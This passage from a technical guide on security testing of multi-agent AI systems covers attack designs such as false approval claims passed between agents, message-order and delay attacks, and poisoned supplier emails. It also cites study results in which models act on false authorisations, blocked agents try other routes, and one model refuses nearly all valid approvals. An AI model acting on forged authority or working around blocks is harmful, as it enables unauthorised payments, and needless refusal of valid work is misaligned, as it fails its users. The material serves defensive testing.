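The catalogue also scores 16 published security frameworks on each item, from 1 for minimal guidance to 3 for a direct and specific remedy. The best framework, from the OWASP Agentic Security Initiative, scored at least 2 on 65.3% of the items but 3 on only 14.5%. Non-determinism was the category with the lowest average across all the frameworks, 1.231, so at most 23% of its scores were above 1. Developers will therefore find little published advice on order and delay.

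The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no framework covers a majority of any category, but the paper's own figures contradict this. The OWASP framework averaged 2.16 on identity and provenance, which is possible only if it scored at least 2 on most of those items. Even a high score shows only that a framework gives advice about a threat, not that the advice works.

### Who can apply a control

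*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, organises the subject by who can act. It describes three tiers of deployment, which differ in how much governance the agents share. It recommends that a company identify its system's tier, choose controls that suit that tier, and recognise where it depends on others. The last column of this table applies the tiers to one problem in the invoice system, getting messages to the payer in a reliable order.

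| Tier | Who governs the agents | What the company could do about order |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | Number and sort all messages in its own software |
| Federated governance | Several organisations, under agreed rules | Agree with the supplier that both sides number their messages |
| Open environment | No central authority | Assume that messages may arrive in any order, and check each payment at its own payment tool |

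The same control can therefore be a software setting in one system and require negotiation in another. Reid and colleagues summarise existing research, so a developer still has to test whether a control works in a particular system.

### Changing one property at a time

A test's result can depend on what the test holds fixed. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents a claim that somebody had approved an action, such as paying an expense. The claim was sometimes false, and the agent making the decision couldn't see the true record.

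In one experiment, the claim reached that agent by different routes, but its final wording was always the same. Across 120 tasks and four models, none of the 27 comparisons between routes showed a clear difference of ten points or more. In another experiment, with 30 tasks, agents along the route could rewrite the message, and 10 of 27 comparisons met the same threshold. For example, one change of route lowered the rate of acting on false claims by 33.3 points with GPT-5.4, but raised it by 6.7 points with Llama 4 Maverick.

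The route therefore seems to matter mainly because agents change the text as they pass it on. This conclusion is tentative, because the routes differed in several respects and three of the four models showed no effect. But a test that let agents rewrite messages and reported only "the effect of topology" would have combined the effect of the route with the effect of the rewriting.

A developer can avoid this by deciding in advance what stays the same:

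| Property to vary | What to hold fixed | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking order | Models, prompts, tasks and number of turns | The texts change too, so the result isn't an effect of position alone |
| Delivery order | The finished texts, replayed from a record | Live agents write new texts in each run |
| Delay | The texts and, where possible, their order | A delay that also reorders messages tests two things |
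| Message budget | The original note and the receiver's access to other sources | A receiver that can open the original may hide the loss |
| Topology | Models, tools, roles and total number of model calls | A mesh may do better only because its agents write more |
| Filter placement | The filter's model, instructions and threshold | A filter that also gains a history has changed in two ways |

In part of their study of failure logs, Liu and colleagues ran four topologies 102 times each, on the same code and with agent names that gave no hint of the topology.

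The software that carries the messages also needs to stay the same between testing and deployment. According to *Message-Oriented Middleware Systems* (2026), products that relay messages between programs offer different guarantees about order. Some preserve the order of two messages only if they come from the same sender and take the same path. Under a stronger guarantee, every receiver on a shared channel gets the messages in the same order, whoever sent them. A developer who tests on one product and deploys on another may therefore change the delivery order without noticing.

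*An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) shows that the order of messages among three agents can vary even when each link delivers its own messages first in, first out, because each link may carry only one message. This is how the fallback request in the spending example could overtake the original one. A test should therefore record the order in which each agent read its messages.

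### Baselines and stronger attackers

A test also needs a single agent for comparison, with the same task, documents and tools and a similar token allowance. Without it, a developer can't tell whether an attack succeeded because of the channel or would have fooled the model anyway. Either setup can be safer. GPT-4o completed more harmful browser tasks in a star network of agents than alone, but single agents that read a whole transcript leaked more private facts than agents that received a short note with an explicit rule.

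Safety tests should report results on harmless tasks alongside attack results. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, an action needed approval from two of three signers. Claude Sonnet 5 took the action in only 0.8% of the cases where the claim of approval was true. A payment agent that behaved this way would be safe from most false approvals but nearly useless, because it would also fail to act on almost all valid ones.

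Testing with a fixed attack understates the risk because a real attacker can adapt. In the delay experiments by Moafi and Vashagh, the fixed order had no effect on GPT-5.6 Terra in one task, but an order found by searching did. They also cite work showing that whether an injected instruction succeeds depends on when it appears. A benchmark that always inserts the instruction at the same step tests only one possible timing.

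The highest success rate found in a search for the best attack is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time in all six speaking orders of a three-agent team. With 30 trials per order, the highest of the six measured rates would average about 62% by chance. The developer should use one set of trials to find the order with the highest success rate, then measure that order's rate in new trials.

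### Proposed, authorised and carried out

"The attack succeeded" can mean that an agent asked for a harmful action or that the action happened. Zhu and colleagues separate three events: an agent proposes an action by asking a tool to perform it, the required signers authorise it by approving it, and the tool carries it out by making the change.

Suppose the payment tool in the invoice system is supposed to require a signed confirmation from Priya. The false note from the checker could lead to several outcomes:

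| Situation | Proposed | Authorised | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payer believes the note, and the tool checks for the signature | Yes | No | No |
| The payer believes the note, and the tool doesn't check | Yes | No | Yes |
| The payer believes the note, and the attacker has Priya's signing key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The payer doubts the note and asks Priya | No | No | No |

A test that counts only completed transfers would give the same score to a payer that rejected the note and one that accepted it and requested a transfer that a check then blocked. The difference matters if the payer later gets a tool without that check. A test that counts only requests would treat a blocked transfer as a loss.

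On 48 tasks with invalid authorisation, Nemotron 3 Super requested the action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool carried out none of these requests because it is designed to reject every invalid authorisation, so the lack of executed actions does not measure the models' judgement.

After 257 refusals, the researchers showed the agents the correct record, and the agents chose a safe next step every time. An agent that doesn't receive the correct record may behave differently. In the *ORBIT* experiments, blocked agents tried another approach.

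A valid authorisation can still support a false claim. Zhu and colleagues define the "authority cut" as the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce such an authorisation. The authority cut is one if one person alone can approve a change of bank details, and two if any two of three people must sign. This count holds only if each signer controls a separate key. If one compromised agent can use two people's keys, requiring two signatures protects no better than requiring one.

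They tested this with Llama on 80 tasks. The system carried out no false actions when the number of compromised signers was below the threshold, and carried out all of them when the number reached it. The result illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about how models behave. Llama was the only model to pass the preliminary checks, which partly depended on its behaviour. In a separate test, Llama chose the protected action on 98.3% of false claims that nobody had signed.

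### How many runs are enough

Three agents can speak in 3! = 6 orders, so 30 trials per order make 180 runs. That sounds thorough, but it can leave a large difference uncertain. Suppose an attack succeeds in 9 of 30 trials when the checker speaks first and in 15 of 30 when it speaks last. The rates are 30% and 50%, and the approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/30 + 0.5 × 0.5/30) = 0.20 ± 0.24

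The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from −4 to 44 points, so speaking last might be slightly safer or far more dangerous. If the true rates were 30% and 50%, a test of this size would detect the difference only a little over a third of the time.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about this many independent runs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/d²

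The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For 30% and 50%, n is 91. Among 20-point differences, the one between 40% and 60% needs the most runs, at 95 per group, so 100 per group are enough for any difference of that size. A 10-point difference needs roughly four times as many.

The delay experiments used 30 trials per message order. That was enough to show Qwen3's rise from 0% to 100%, but Gemini's rise from 10% to 30% on the microgrid task (3 trials to 9) could be chance.

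The number of runs needed depends on the question being tested. Comparing every speaking order with every other involves 15 comparisons, and some would look significant by chance. Dividing the usual 5% error rate among them raises the requirement to about 172 runs per order, or 1,032 in total. Testing only whether the checker should speak first or last takes fewer runs. The checker speaks first in two of the six orders and last in another two, so 50 runs per order give 100 for each position.

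A reasonable plan for the invoice system would then use 50 different invoices:

| Part of the test | Runs |
|---|---|
| Three agents, six orders, with a poisoned supplier email | 300 |
| Three agents, six orders, without an attack | 300 |
| Single agent, each invoice twice, with the same email | 100 |
| Single agent, each invoice twice, without an attack | 100 |
| Total | 800 |

Using different invoices matters because runs on the same invoice are correlated, like the votes of similar models. By the same formula, if that correlation is 0.3, ten runs on each of ten invoices estimate a single success rate only as precisely as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 27, independent runs.

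Running the same 50 invoices under every message order prevents the hard ones from collecting in one group. The invoice should then be the unit of analysis. Zhu and colleagues did the equivalent by redrawing tasks at random 5,000 times, keeping each task's runs together, to see how much the result varied. If the effect of order differs greatly between invoices, 50 may still be too few.

A success rate of zero also needs a confidence interval. If none of 30 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 10%. It takes about 300 attacks without a success to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Even then, the result applies only to the attacks tested.

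### What current benchmarks vary

Many established tests, such as AgentDojo and ToolEmu, cover a single agent with tools. Zhu and colleagues describe two multi-agent tests that earlier sections haven't covered. MASTER tests security across agent roles and topologies, and MasDrift tests whether limits on authority still apply when agents delegate work. The table compares these with tests described earlier.

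| Test | What it measures | What it varies in the channel |
|---|---|---|
| *NetSafe* | Spread of false information | Topology |
| MASTER | Security of agents in different roles | Topology |
| MasDrift | Whether limits on authority survive delegation | Multi-agent architecture |
| *CalBench* | Loss of private information | Compares first speakers with later ones |
| *Async-RBench* | Task success and responses to outdated or duplicate reports | Batched or asynchronous delivery |
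| Moafi and Vashagh | Steering of a decision | Delivery order, changed through delays |
| *Facts Without Rules* | Survival of rules in handoffs | Message length and format |

Most of the tests in this list that involve order, delay or bandwidth have no attacker. The exception is the delay attack, which involved only one agent. ACIArena, AgentLeak and *MADBench* test attacks or leaks among several agents, but they focus mainly on injected instructions, private data and collusion. A good score on one of them doesn't show that a system would stay safe if its messages arrived late, arrived in another order or were limited to 25 words.

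Developers could fill part of this gap with existing tools. They could run the ACIArena attacks while a controller like the one in *Async-RBench* holds back chosen messages, then repeat the attacks with a word limit on handoffs. The ordinary ACIArena score would serve as the baseline.
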